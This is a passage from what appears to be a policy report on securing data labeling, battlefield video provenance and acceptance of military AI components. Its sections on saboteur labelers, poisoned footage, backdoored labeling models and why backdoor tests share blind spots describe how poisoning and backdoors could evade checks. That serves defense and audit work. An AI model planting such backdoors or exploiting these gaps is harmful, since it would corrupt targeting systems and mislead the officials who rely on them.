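Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to find objects in drone video with AI, began in April 2017. At least some of the people who labeled its training images were not analysts, although Defense News (2018) wrote that analysts had to do this work. According to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw overhead images and labeling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a website that pays people for small online tasks and was later called Figure Eight. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed the company's role and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The site had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States. The Intercept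 does not report where the Maven labelers lived, so it is unclear whether anyone in Russia saw the images.

Labelers can see what a task is about even when the customer's name is hidden. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes labeling overhead images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site for a customer called GeoHIVE. At first she looked for whales, tortoises and solar panels. Later she was told to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and tire tracks in a desert. She suspected that someone would use the labels to catch people, and she stopped. GeoHIVE belonged to the satellite company Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but Kauffman does not know who ordered that task.

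Workers who prepare language data may not know who will use it. The Australian company Appen, which recruits gig workers worldwide, held $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Two of the contracts mention Somali. Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya, and one of them, a refugee, transcribed recordings of news reports and public meetings without knowing who the work was for. The reporters could not establish whether his transcripts went to the military.

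A platform can also accidentally reveal who its customers are. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found that Toloka, another crowd-work site, let reporters see which company had ordered each task. Two of the companies were Russian firms training facial recognition software. A foreign intelligence service could identify an army's contractor in the same way by registering as a worker.

### Sequoia and Scale AI

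The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the armed forces, took over Maven in 2022. Its Sequoia contract is the US government's largest AI data labeling project so far, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. NGA (2024) requested proposals for a single contract lasting up to seven years and worth up to $708 million. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup that specializes in labeling for classified systems, won it in September 2025. Other agencies can buy labeling through Sequoia, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

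One of the startup's partners is Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, whose GeoHIVE tasks Kauffman found on Mechanical Turk. This shows that the same company can do both kinds of work, but not that Sequoia's images go to a public site.

Scale AI, another large labeling company, advertises annotation experts with security clearances and a workforce in St. Louis in *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector*, while its subsidiary Outlier pays independent contractors by the task, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). Scale's defense business now extends beyond labeling. *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) describes a May 2026 agreement for data analysis and decision support, worth five times as much as one from September 2025.

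The army cannot tell from a supplier's name alone who will see its images. Arends describes labeling contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The detector's contract should name the labeling site and the group of workers, and forbid the firm from sending frames anywhere else without written approval.

### Rules on foreign nationals

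Section 1692 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 restricts access to the department's cloud computing systems by people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress acted after ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had American "digital escorts" supervise the engineers. The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. A labeling firm would have the same weakness if the cleared person supervising its labelers could not tell one model of tank from another.

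Published accounts differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, as does the amendment Stefanik proposed in the House, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). ProPublica describes a ban on anyone based in those countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) uses the words "physically located". A ban based on citizenship would cover a Chinese citizen who labels images in Virginia but not an American who labels them in Shanghai, while a ban based on location would do the reverse. A contractor should check the enacted text and, if doubt remains, exclude both citizens of the listed countries and anyone based there.

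GovWin adds that the ban covers indirect access and receiving information, and that it applies even when an American supervises. On either reading, the ban does not cover a Kenyan labeler in Nairobi. It may also stop applying if the contractor copies the frames from a Pentagon cloud to a commercial labeling site, where they are easier to steal. Export-control law can separately require a license before a foreign national sees technical data about weapons. The army can close most of the gap by writing its own limits on who may see the images and applying them wherever the images go.

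### Comparing cost, speed and exposure

Crowd labor is cheap. Kauffman earned 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images, roughly 2 to 6 cents each. The Intercept reports that some crowd sites pay as little as $1 an hour, and Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts average pay in Brazil below $2. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that Chinese AI companies pay some Kenyan labelers about $5.42 for a shift of up to 12 hours. Prices per label for cleared staff are harder to find. Sequoia's ceiling averages about $101 million a year, but the number of labels this buys can't be worked out from that figure.

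| Method | Cost | Speed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore crowd | Lowest wages, about $1 to $2 an hour | Fast, since thousands can work at once | Strangers in many countries see images and instructions |
| Vetted domestic staff | Domestic wages, plus background checks | Slower to expand | Known employees see unclassified images |
| Cleared facility | Highest, because of clearances and secure rooms | Limited by the number of cleared people | Few people see the images, which may be classified |
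| AI model with human review | Low for each extra frame, after setup | Fastest | Depends on where the model runs and who reviews |

For a small dataset, crowd labor rarely saves enough to justify the security risk. If three people label each of the detector's 60,000 frames and each label takes 30 seconds, the work takes 1,500 hours, or about four weeks for ten people. Crowd workers at $2 an hour would cost $3,000, and cleared staff at an assumed $60 an hour would cost $90,000. An army buying a combat system can afford the difference. For 10 million frames, the same rates give $500,000 and $15 million, so the army has a stronger reason to divide the work. Uncleared workers could draw a box around every vehicle, and cleared staff could then mark which ones are tanks. The uncleared workers would not be told which vehicles matter, but the frames could still reveal where the drone was flying.

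### Labeling by AI models

NGA's plan for Sequoia called for "manual inputs", according to Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort*. Later, in August 2026, Enabled Intelligence partnered with the AI company Seekr to use AI agents for faster labeling and quality checks on NGA work. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports an accuracy of 95%, which is the company's own figure.

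A program can be 95% accurate overall and still fail completely on the most important class. If 5% of the vehicles are tanks, a program that never labels anything as a tank can still label 95% of the vehicles correctly. The army should ask for the error rate in each class, measured on its own images.

AI labelers also repeat the same mistake. A model trained without images of snow may mislabel every tank in snow, whereas if one tired person mislabels a tank, other people may label the next one correctly. Running the same model three times does not produce three independent labels. A reviewer may accept the model's suggestion without looking closely. The firm can test for this by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of the frames and comparing the reviewers' labels on those frames with their labels on the rest.

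The labeling model needs the same checks on its origin as any other component. If it has a backdoor, the person who planted it can mislabel chosen frames without an insider at the labeling firm. If DeepSeek made the model, the contractor would violate the ban in section 1532 by using it for the detector.

Some labels can come from instruments rather than people. Acubed's *Manual Data Labeling for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI* describes an automatic landing system that has to predict an aircraft's position relative to the runway, which people cannot label by looking at a picture. An army could put position trackers on its own vehicles during exercises and use the recorded positions to label images of them, without showing the images to outsiders. People would still have to label images of enemy vehicles, which will not carry trackers.

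### Test items and agreement scores

The labeling firm or the army can measure each labeler's accuracy by mixing test items into their work. These are frames whose correct labels the army already knows. A labeler who gets 90 out of 100 test items right is about 90% accurate, give or take 6 percentage points.

Randomly chosen test items usually catch careless labelers but often miss saboteurs. If 2% of frames contain a tank, 100 test items will include about two, so a labeler who calls every tank a truck will get only about two wrong because of it. The army should therefore add perhaps 30 frames with tanks. An honest labeler who is 90% accurate will get about 27 of them right, and the saboteur will get none. Someone who mislabels only tanks next to a red car will still pass unless the test includes that scene. Labelers may also recognize test items they have seen before, so the army needs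 to keep adding new ones, and it should not give the labeling firm the answers.

When nobody knows the correct labels, the firm can have two people label the same frames and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading for rare objects, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

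Here $p_o$ is the share of frames on which the two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeler reports a tank in 10% of frames and they agree on 90% of frames. By chance they would agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2$, or 82%, so kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each labeler confirms only half of the tanks that the other reports.

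The usual score for boxes is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The same misplacement lowers this score much more for small objects. If one labeler's box sits two pixels to the side of another's, the score is 0.96 for boxes 100 pixels wide but 0.67 for boxes 10 pixels wide. Acubed warns that developers overlook the quality of manual labels partly because common models were trained on pictures in which a cat or dog fills more than half the frame. Vehicles in drone video may be only a few pixels wide, so the army should set its standard for boxes by the vehicle's size in the image.

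### Three votes on one frame

Having several people label each frame protects against individual errors. Suppose the only choices are "tank" and "truck", and three labelers are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2\%$$

Suppose three labelers vote on each frame, and one always calls a tank a truck. The majority is then right about a tank only if both honest labelers are right. If each is independently right 90% of the time, that happens $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the time, which is worse than using a single honest labeler. If two labelers collude, they outvote the third on every tank. With five labelers, the majority is right on 94.8% of tanks if one is lying and 72.9% if two are.

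The army can catch more false labels from three labelers by sending every disagreement to an expert instead of counting votes. If each honest labeler is wrong 10% of the time, one liar's false "truck" goes undetected only when both honest labelers make the same mistake, which happens 1% of the time. With two liars, it goes undetected whenever the third labeler is wrong, or 10% of the time. The extra work is moderate, since three honest labelers would disagree on 27% of frames. This method still depends on the labelers working separately. If one person controls all three accounts, or the instructions are wrong, there will be no disagreement to investigate.

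Randomly assigning labelers to frames makes collusion harder. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 labelers are working together, and software picks three people at random for each frame. At least two of the five would be picked for about 0.6% of frames, giving them a majority on about 7 of 1,200 frames with tanks. If labelers can choose their own tasks, the five could try to take the same frames every time.

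### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful labeler and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene model, a standard statistical method, estimates how reliable each person is from the pattern of agreement and weights the answers accordingly. For labeler $j$, let $\pi_j(l \mid z)$ be the probability of writing label $l$ when the true class is $z$. After $n$ labelers have answered, the probability of each true class is

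$$P(z \mid l_1, \ldots, l_n) \propto P(z)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j(l_j \mid z)$$

where $P(z)$ is how common the class is. The computer begins by treating the majority answers as correct and uses them to estimate each person's error rates. It then recalculates the probable label for every frame, giving more weight to the people who seem reliable, and uses the new labels to improve its estimates of the error rates. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

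Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common. Anna labels 95% of tanks and 90% of trucks as "truck", so her label carries almost no information. Ben and Carl are each right 90% of the time. If Anna and Ben label a frame "truck" and Carl labels it "tank", the majority answer is "truck". But Ben's and Carl's labels cancel out, and the model gives a 51% chance that the vehicle is a tank, so the frame should go to an expert.

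The army can also use the estimates to decide where to look for sabotage. In a dataset with few tanks, Anna's overall accuracy might look normal, but her separate error rate for tanks would not. However, the model has the same weakness as the vote. If colluding labelers form the majority on tanks, it will rate them as reliable and the honest labeler as unreliable. Test items with known answers can correct this, because their true labels don't have to be estimated. A saboteur who mislabels only five tanks out of several hundred will hardly change the estimates, so the army has to check for such rare errors by relabeling a sample itself, using the sampling formula given earlier for poisoned data.

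### How working conditions affect labels

Low pay and tight deadlines can undermine these checks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation standards among the complaints of US data workers, so hiring domestically does not by itself solve the problem. A labeler paid by the task loses money by taking a second look at a blurred vehicle. Paying by the hour, and paying for training, removes the incentive to rush. Informal hiring also makes it hard to know who is doing the work. The Decoder described Kenyan labelers who got their jobs over WhatsApp without contracts. A firm that recruits this way cannot show that each account belongs to a different person.

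Fear of punishment can keep workers from reporting problems. In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced more than 1,000 job cuts in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Workers told Arends that the company blamed a Swedish newspaper's report on intimate footage captured by Meta's camera glasses. One said managers had looked for the leakers and threatened to "deal with" them. Although the army has good reason to punish someone who leaks drone footage, a labeler who notices a colleague relabeling tanks as trucks should not have to report it through a manager who might retaliate. The House subcommittee's draft on AI incidents would allow direct reports to the department.

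Kauffman proposes that platforms let workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. This could also help the army, because people who strongly object to military work have a motive to do it badly or talk about it. But on an open crowd site, the same option would let an enemy identify which tasks were military. The army can avoid this problem by keeping sensitive images off such sites and hiring vetted staff who know that the customer is military and have agreed to the work.

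## Origin and custody of battlefield and coalition data

Careful labelers still produce a bad dataset if the footage isn't what it appears to be. The vehicle detector's contractor gets some of its video from the front and some from an ally. Its engineers weren't there when the drones filmed it, so they need a record of who filmed each clip, when and where, and who has handled it since. Ukraine is the most useful real example because in 2026 it began letting foreign companies train models on its combat video.

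### Ukraine's drone video

Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone footage since Russia's invasion in February 2022, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* puts the recent rate of collection at terabytes a day. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, called this data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries.

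Only a small part of the archive has labels. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a labeled dataset of 5 million frames. Most come from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which retells a New York Times report, gives the figure as 5 million videos. At 30 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last about 46 hours, while 5 million half-minute videos would last almost 42,000 hours. The ministry runs the platform, so its count of frames is safer to rely on.

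A buyer should also ask how many separate flights the frames come from, because a thousand frames of one tank are little more useful for training than ten. In March 2026 Fedorov spoke of "tens of thousands of combat flights", according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. That would average roughly 50 to 500 labeled frames per flight.

### Who may train on it

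Ukraine has run two platforms for developers. It launched the Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026, using software from the American company Palantir, mainly to help companies build drones that intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones. At that time, only Ukrainian companies could use it because the data was sensitive, according to Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). On 12 March the government approved a second project that is also open to foreign partners, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Its platform is Avengers Labs, which holds the 5 million frames. In late November Ukraine announced that it would merge the Dataroom into Avengers Labs, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026).

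| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets | Over 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones |
| Ukrainian users | More than 150 developers by November 2026 | More than 30 companies by September 2026 |
| Foreign users | None at launch | Up to 12 British companies; Denmark |
| Results | Almost 400 trained models | Three products in use at the front |

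Britain signed its agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. It was the first foreign government to get access to Ukraine's AI training platform, although Ukraine had shared combat data for AI training with allies before, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). Denmark announced an agreement on 17 November, and its armed forces' new AI Centre will carry it out, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026).

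LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) gives the terms for British companies, and the Ukrainian ministry and press add several more:

- The British defense ministry picks the companies by competition, and each must then pass Ukraine's export-control checks.
- Applicants to the platform may not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, businesses there, or a presence in occupied territory. They may not be under sanctions.
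- Companies train and test their models inside the platform. They cannot view the footage directly or download it.
- Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay, to protect its troops.
- Access is free, according to Головне в Україні. In return, companies must give Ukraine's forces licenses for the software they build, a condition that Главком's *Україна відкрила союзникам доступ до унікальної бази даних із фронту* also reports.

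EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) reports that the announcements about the Dataroom do not identify who owns its datasets or whether Palantir may keep or reuse them. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that was a general statement of policy. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman, has publicly questioned what the country gets in return for its data.

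### Secrecy limits a buyer's own checks

These terms protect Ukraine's secrets well but give a foreign buyer little assurance that the footage is reliable. The ownership checks apply to the companies that use the data, not to the people who supply it. A British company that cannot see the frames cannot inspect a random sample, recheck the labels or look for staged scenes. Anonymizing the footage may also remove details of the unit and location, which an investigator would need to trace a bad batch.

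The platform tests finished models by counting false alarms and missed targets. However, if the test frames come from the same archive as the training frames, any consistent labeling error will appear in both, and a model that repeats the error will score well. The army should therefore also test the model on its own footage.

Two further measures would not require Ukraine to give up its secrets. Its staff could run a partner's audit software inside the platform and report only the totals, and a few cleared inspectors could look at a random sample on a Ukrainian screen. Ukraine could also give its partners a sealed version of whatever it removes. For each clip, it would join the hidden details $r$ (unit, place and exact time) to a long random number $s$ and hand over only the hash:

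$$c = H(r \,\|\, s)$$

If a batch later turns out to be false, Ukraine can reveal $r$ and $s$, and the partner can check that they produce the hash $c$. Without the random number, an outsider could hash every likely combination of unit and place until one matched, because armies have a limited number of both. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the details since Ukraine handed it over, but the details may have been wrong from the start.

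### One clip from the drone to the training set

Suppose an ally's drone crew films a tank and three trucks on a forest road for 40 seconds. The ally passes the clip to the detector's contractor, who keeps two frames per second, so the training set gains 80 frames. The table lists what people should record at each step and where the record is likely to have gaps.

| Step | What to record | Likely break |
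|---|---|---|
| Filming | Drone and camera identifiers, time, position of the drone and of the ground in view | A cheap drone stores none of this |
| Reception on the ground | Unit, receiving device, hash of the recording | The crew films the screen with a phone and sends that |
| Upload | Account, time of arrival, any change of format | The system compresses the video again, so its hash changes |
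| Editing | Every cut, blur and deleted detail, and who approved it | The editor saves over the original |
| Labeling | Version of the instructions, labeler, reason for calling the vehicle a tank | The final file has only the class |
| Release | Countries and purposes allowed, expiry date | The limits are on the folder, and someone copies the frames out of it |
| Training | Source clip of every frame, hash of the resulting weights | Frames get new numbers with no link to the clip |

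Most gaps in custody records occur because people are in a hurry, and a crew under fire has more urgent tasks than paperwork. Software should therefore record as much as possible automatically. The contractor can still use a clip with gaps in its record, but should mark it so that engineers can remove all such clips if a problem appears.

Permitted purposes deserve their own field, because data can be used far from the battlefield. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, a British government press release, describes a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into sensors. The sensors will first protect a British defense site from protesters and spies, and the government suggests using them later at airports and prisons.

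A custody log records each transfer and change. To make later tampering visible, the software can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$\ell_i = H(\ell_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $\ell_i$ is its hash. If someone rewrites an entry from March, every hash after it changes. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the ally should send the latest hash to the army every day. A rewritten log would then not match the hashes the army already has.

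### Signatures, embedded metadata and release labels

A camera can sign video as it records, using a private key stored in a protected chip. It signs each segment of a few seconds together with the time and position, so a lost radio signal spoils only a few segments. This protects a clip from the moment of filming, before any contractor could check it.

Many small attack drones send analog video, which cannot be signed until a receiver on the ground digitizes it. Cutting or compressing a signed video invalidates the signature, so the editing software has to sign a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the edited version, much as a build attestation links a model to its inputs.

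NATO's standard for military video, STANAG 4609, stores a stream of metadata in the same file as the video. The metadata can include the time, the drone's position and heading, the coordinates of the ground at the center of the frame, and a security marking. A program can use it to match each frame to a place on the map. The usual metadata format includes a short checksum, which detects transmission errors but not deliberate edits, because anyone who changes the position can recompute it. The stream therefore still needs a digital signature. The metadata is also lost when an engineer saves single frames as ordinary image files, unless the software copies it into a separate record for each frame.

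STANAG 4774 defines a confidentiality label that software can read. The label identifies the security policy that applies, the classification, and categories such as the countries that may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label inside the file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate file that refers to it. A digital signature can cover both the label and the data. Without one, someone could move a permissive label onto a restricted file.

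These labels control who may see data, while a supplier of training footage also cares about what people do with it. The army and its ally would have to agree on extra markings, such as "may train detectors" or "no use in weapons". They also need a rule for labeling the finished model. The cautious rule is that a model may go only to countries that were allowed to receive every part of its training data:

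$$R_{\text{model}} = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \cdots \cap R_n$$

If the ally's footage may go to the United States, Britain and Denmark, and the aerial imagery may go to the United States, Britain and Australia, the detector trained on both may go only to the United States and Britain. With many sources, the list soon shrinks to one country. An owner can agree to a wider release of the weights, since they reveal much less than the video, but the army should get that agreement before training.

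### Decoys, captured drones and old videos

A drone clip with a valid signature and an accurate record of its source, time and place can still show an inflatable tank that an honest labeler marks as "tank". Training on many such clips teaches the detector to treat decoys as tanks, and the enemy can then use decoys to draw fire. An enemy could also repeatedly show trucks with an unusual marking where drones will film them. If the model learns to associate the marking with trucks, the enemy can later paint it on tanks to make the model mistake them for trucks.

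Labelers can guard against decoys by recording why they believed each vehicle was real. A thermal image of a warm engine is fair evidence, though a heater can imitate one. A close view of the wreck after a strike is better. The contractor can then give confirmed vehicles more weight in training and limit the number of frames from any one scene, so that a single decoy filmed from many angles cannot dominate a class.

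Small drones often crash or fall into enemy hands, and whoever recovers one may be able to use its key to sign false video. Reporting the loss does not fully solve this, because the enemy can set the drone's clock back so that new video appears to predate the capture. The army should therefore accept a video segment from a lost drone only if the segment's hash reached an army server before the loss. Keys that expire after a day or a single mission would limit the damage further.

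An enemy can also corrupt the metadata without touching the drone. Both sides in Ukraine interfere with satellite navigation, and a false signal can make a drone record the wrong position and then sign it. Software can catch crude errors, such as two positions recorded a minute apart but 12 kilometers from each other, which would mean the drone was flying at 720 kilometers an hour. An analyst has to compare the picture with a map to catch subtler errors.

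Social media is the worst source. Platforms usually strip metadata and compress videos again, and people repost old clips as new ones. Scenes from the video game Arma 3 have circulated as real combat. A fingerprint designed to survive compression can find earlier copies of the same video, and shadows offer a check on the claimed date. On level ground, an object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

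$$L = \frac{h}{\tan \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the sun's height above the horizon. At noon in late June in eastern Ukraine, at 48 degrees north, the sun is about 65 degrees high, so a truck 3 meters tall casts a shadow of about 1.4 meters. If the shadow in the clip is 6 meters long, the claimed date or time is wrong. The contractor could use social-media clips that pass such checks to test the detector on unusual scenes, but has little reason to train on them when it can get footage from a known unit.

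### Errors that pass from one ally to another

In August 2026 a defense source confirmed that Britain was considering using Avengers Labs data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If Ukrainian labelers had mistaken one type of civilian crane truck for a missile launcher, British and Danish models trained on the same frames would repeat the mistake, and their developers could not see the mislabeled frames.

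If allies train their models on the same mislabeled data, commanders might take agreement between those models as confirmation. Three detectors that make independent errors and each wrongly flag a crane truck 5% of the time will all flag the same one about once in 8,000 cases. They may flag it together every time if they learned the error from the same labels. Allied staff who compare results therefore need to know which datasets their models share. An ally that discovers a bad batch must also be able to tell everyone who trained on it, which requires a list of recipients for every release.

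### Sharing through NATO and AUKUS

Neither NATO nor AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, gives its members a general right to each other's footage. Under NATO's security rules, the country that produced classified information (the originator) decides who else may receive it. Before Denmark gives the army a clip from a third country, it should have that country's permission. NATO has been developing an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem in which members can offer data to one another, but each owner still sets the conditions.

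Ukraine is outside NATO, so it needs separate arrangements. It has joined CFBLNet, a multinational test network, as a guest sponsored by NATO's communications agency, according to Charter 97's *Ukraine Joins CFBLNet Multinational Initiative*. Members use the network to test systems together, including those marked "Secret". Ukraine could use it to test the detector securely with allies, but it is not a shared archive of training data.

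AUKUS members have exchanged AI models as well as data. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries flew drones together, swapped models and retrained some of the models in flight. Since September 2024, a US export rule has also let approved British and Australian companies receive many defense items and technical data without individual licenses, apart from a list of excluded technologies. A model is easier to exchange than the video it was trained on, and reveals less. But the partner that receives the model has even less chance to check the footage, so the training record should be sent with the weights.

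### When an ally withdraws its footage

An ally may withdraw footage because a new government objects to its use, the clips expose a secret, or they turn out to be false. Deleting the files is simple if the contractor knows where every copy is. Removing their influence from a trained model is harder, because each clip has slightly changed millions of weights and engineers cannot simply subtract those changes.

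The most thorough solution is to retrain the model without the withdrawn clips. This is practical for the vehicle detector because fine-tuning an image model takes hours rather than weeks. Testing the new version and installing it on every drone will take longer. The contractor can save work by keeping a copy of the weights before adding each ally's footage. If an ally withdraws clips, the contractor can return to the copy made before that footage was added and repeat only the later steps.

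If the contractor uses an ensemble of models trained on separate parts of the data, as a defense against poisoning, it needs to retrain only the affected ones. This works only if it planned ahead. Suppose an ally withdraws 40 clips that the contractor had scattered at random among 20 parts. The expected number of affected parts is

$$20\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{40}\right) \approx 17$$

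so the contractor would have to retrain nearly everything. If it had kept that ally's clips together in two parts, it would retrain two models.

Faster methods try to make an existing model "unlearn" the withdrawn clips, for example by running training steps in reverse on them. These methods take little computing power, but the ally has no simple way to confirm that the clips' influence is gone. They may satisfy an ally with a political objection, but they are a poor remedy for poisoned footage because a backdoor could survive them.

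If Ukraine shut a company out of Avengers Labs, a closed platform, the company would keep any weights already installed on its drones but could not retrain them on the same data. It might then have to choose between an aging model and a weaker one trained on other footage. Ukraine does not appear to have announced what happens to finished models in that case. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the detailed terms are in Cabinet Resolution No. 310, though LB.ua gives the number as 31.

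An army should settle these questions in the sharing agreement. A fair agreement might let the ally stop all new training immediately but let the army keep using existing models for a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that a political quarrel does not ground its drones during a war. False or poisoned footage needs a stricter rule. The ally should have to report it within days, and the army should retrain every model trained on it, including fine-tuned and quantized copies it has given to other countries.

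## Deciding to accept a component, and replacing one that fails

The checks on suppliers, files, models, data and labels measure different things, so the army can't add the results into one score. A detector with excellent accuracy is still illegal to use if DeepSeek made its base model. Some checks should be requirements for every component: the law allows its maker, the delivered files match the approved ones, and the contractor has named the base model. The other checks help estimate how likely a hidden fault is. The accepting official considers that likelihood along with the damage a fault could do and the value of the system.

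### The acceptance file

For each system, the official should hold one file containing:

- the legal check, with the developers' names and any written replies from the contracting officer;
- the AI-BOM, including every entry marked unknown or withheld;
- the approved hashes, signatures and build attestations;
- the results of tests for lineage, accuracy, hijacking and backdoors, including the failures;
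- the size and results of every sample of data and labels;
- a list of open gaps, each with a limit on use, a responsible person and a review date;
- a plan for replacing the component;
- the signed decision, with the permitted uses and an expiry date.

The file also needs an argument that connects this evidence to the decision. Courtney describes the "assurance case", a structured argument, based on test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular uses. Each US service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so the Navy doesn't have to read or accept a case that satisfied the Air Force.

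### Who signs for the remaining risk

In the Department of Defense (DoD), an authorizing official signs the decision to accept a component, not the contractor or the tester. *DoDI 8510.01* (2014) requires every system to have such an official, who is responsible for keeping its risk acceptable. The department reissued that instruction as *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). A related memo, *DTM-20-164* (2020), required officials to coordinate cyber risk decisions with the operational authorities those decisions affect. For the vehicle detector, those authorities would include the commander whose troops rely on it.

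The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies this process to AI. A program may adapt the security requirements, but it must record each deviation in the system's security plan for the authorizing official. If a deviation leaves an unmitigated risk, the program must track and close it through a "plan of action and milestones". That works for a missing software patch, but nobody can close a gap such as an unknown training set. The official should leave that entry open, even if test results are clean, and review it at every reauthorization.

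In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced a replacement for its risk management framework, arguing that the old one relied too much on static checklists, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The replacement keeps the decision to authorize, which a chart in the department's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* puts in the fourth of five phases, just before operations.

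An authorization also applies only to a particular setting. According to Courtney, the Army's approval of an AI tool for its office network does not extend to devices in the field. Similarly, approval to run the detector on a ground server would not cover running it on a drone.

### Why several passed tests can share a blind spot

Suppose the army runs three tests for backdoors, and each misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss a given backdoor $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the time. But tests often miss the same backdoors. The staff assistant's capability, political and hijacking tests all use prompts that probably don't contain the trigger, so if one of them misses a backdoor, the others will usually miss it too.

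Let $b$ be the share of backdoors that none of the $n$ tests can detect, and $m_i$ the share of the remaining backdoors that test $i$ misses. If those remaining misses are independent, then

$$P(\text{all tests miss}) = b + (1-b)\prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i \;\geq\; b$$

If half of each test's misses are in the shared blind spot, $b$ is 10% and each $m_i$ is $0.10/0.90$, or about 11%. The three tests together then miss 10.1% of backdoors, more than 12 times the rate for independent tests. Adding ten more tests of the same kind would not bring the miss rate below 10%.

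The army can't measure $b$ directly. It could estimate $b$ by planting practice backdoors and counting how many get past every test, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of backdoor its testers thought of. It would do better to choose checks that examine different things, such as the weights, the training data, the supplier's records and the model's internal values while it runs.

Using separate test teams can also leave gaps in testing. Courtney warns that the department tests AI for operational performance and for security on parallel tracks. The operational test does not require anyone to attack the system, so a system could handle unfamiliar inputs well in that test and still fail against a deliberate attack.

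### A verdict on the staff assistant

Suppose the assistant's base model comes from an American company that has signed a contract with the army. The files match, lineage tests find no barred ancestor, and a scanner finds no backdoor, but the company will not disclose its pretraining data. Disclosure would help only a little, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Buyers are often in this position. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* observes that most organizations will acquire large language models "with little or no method of determining the risks" of running them.

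The official should accept the assistant for work that an officer can check against the original documents, such as summarizing a report, finding a regulation or drafting an order. The approval should expire with the next version or after a year, whichever comes first.

The army's approval of an AI assistant should not yet cover sorting thousands of intelligence reports, because no officer could reread them all. Commanders could realistically ask for this use. According to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Claude's main military task was sifting large volumes of intelligence faster than a human analyst could. If the army later allows such work, analysts should regularly read a random sample of the reports that the assistant marked as unimportant.

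### A verdict on the vehicle detector

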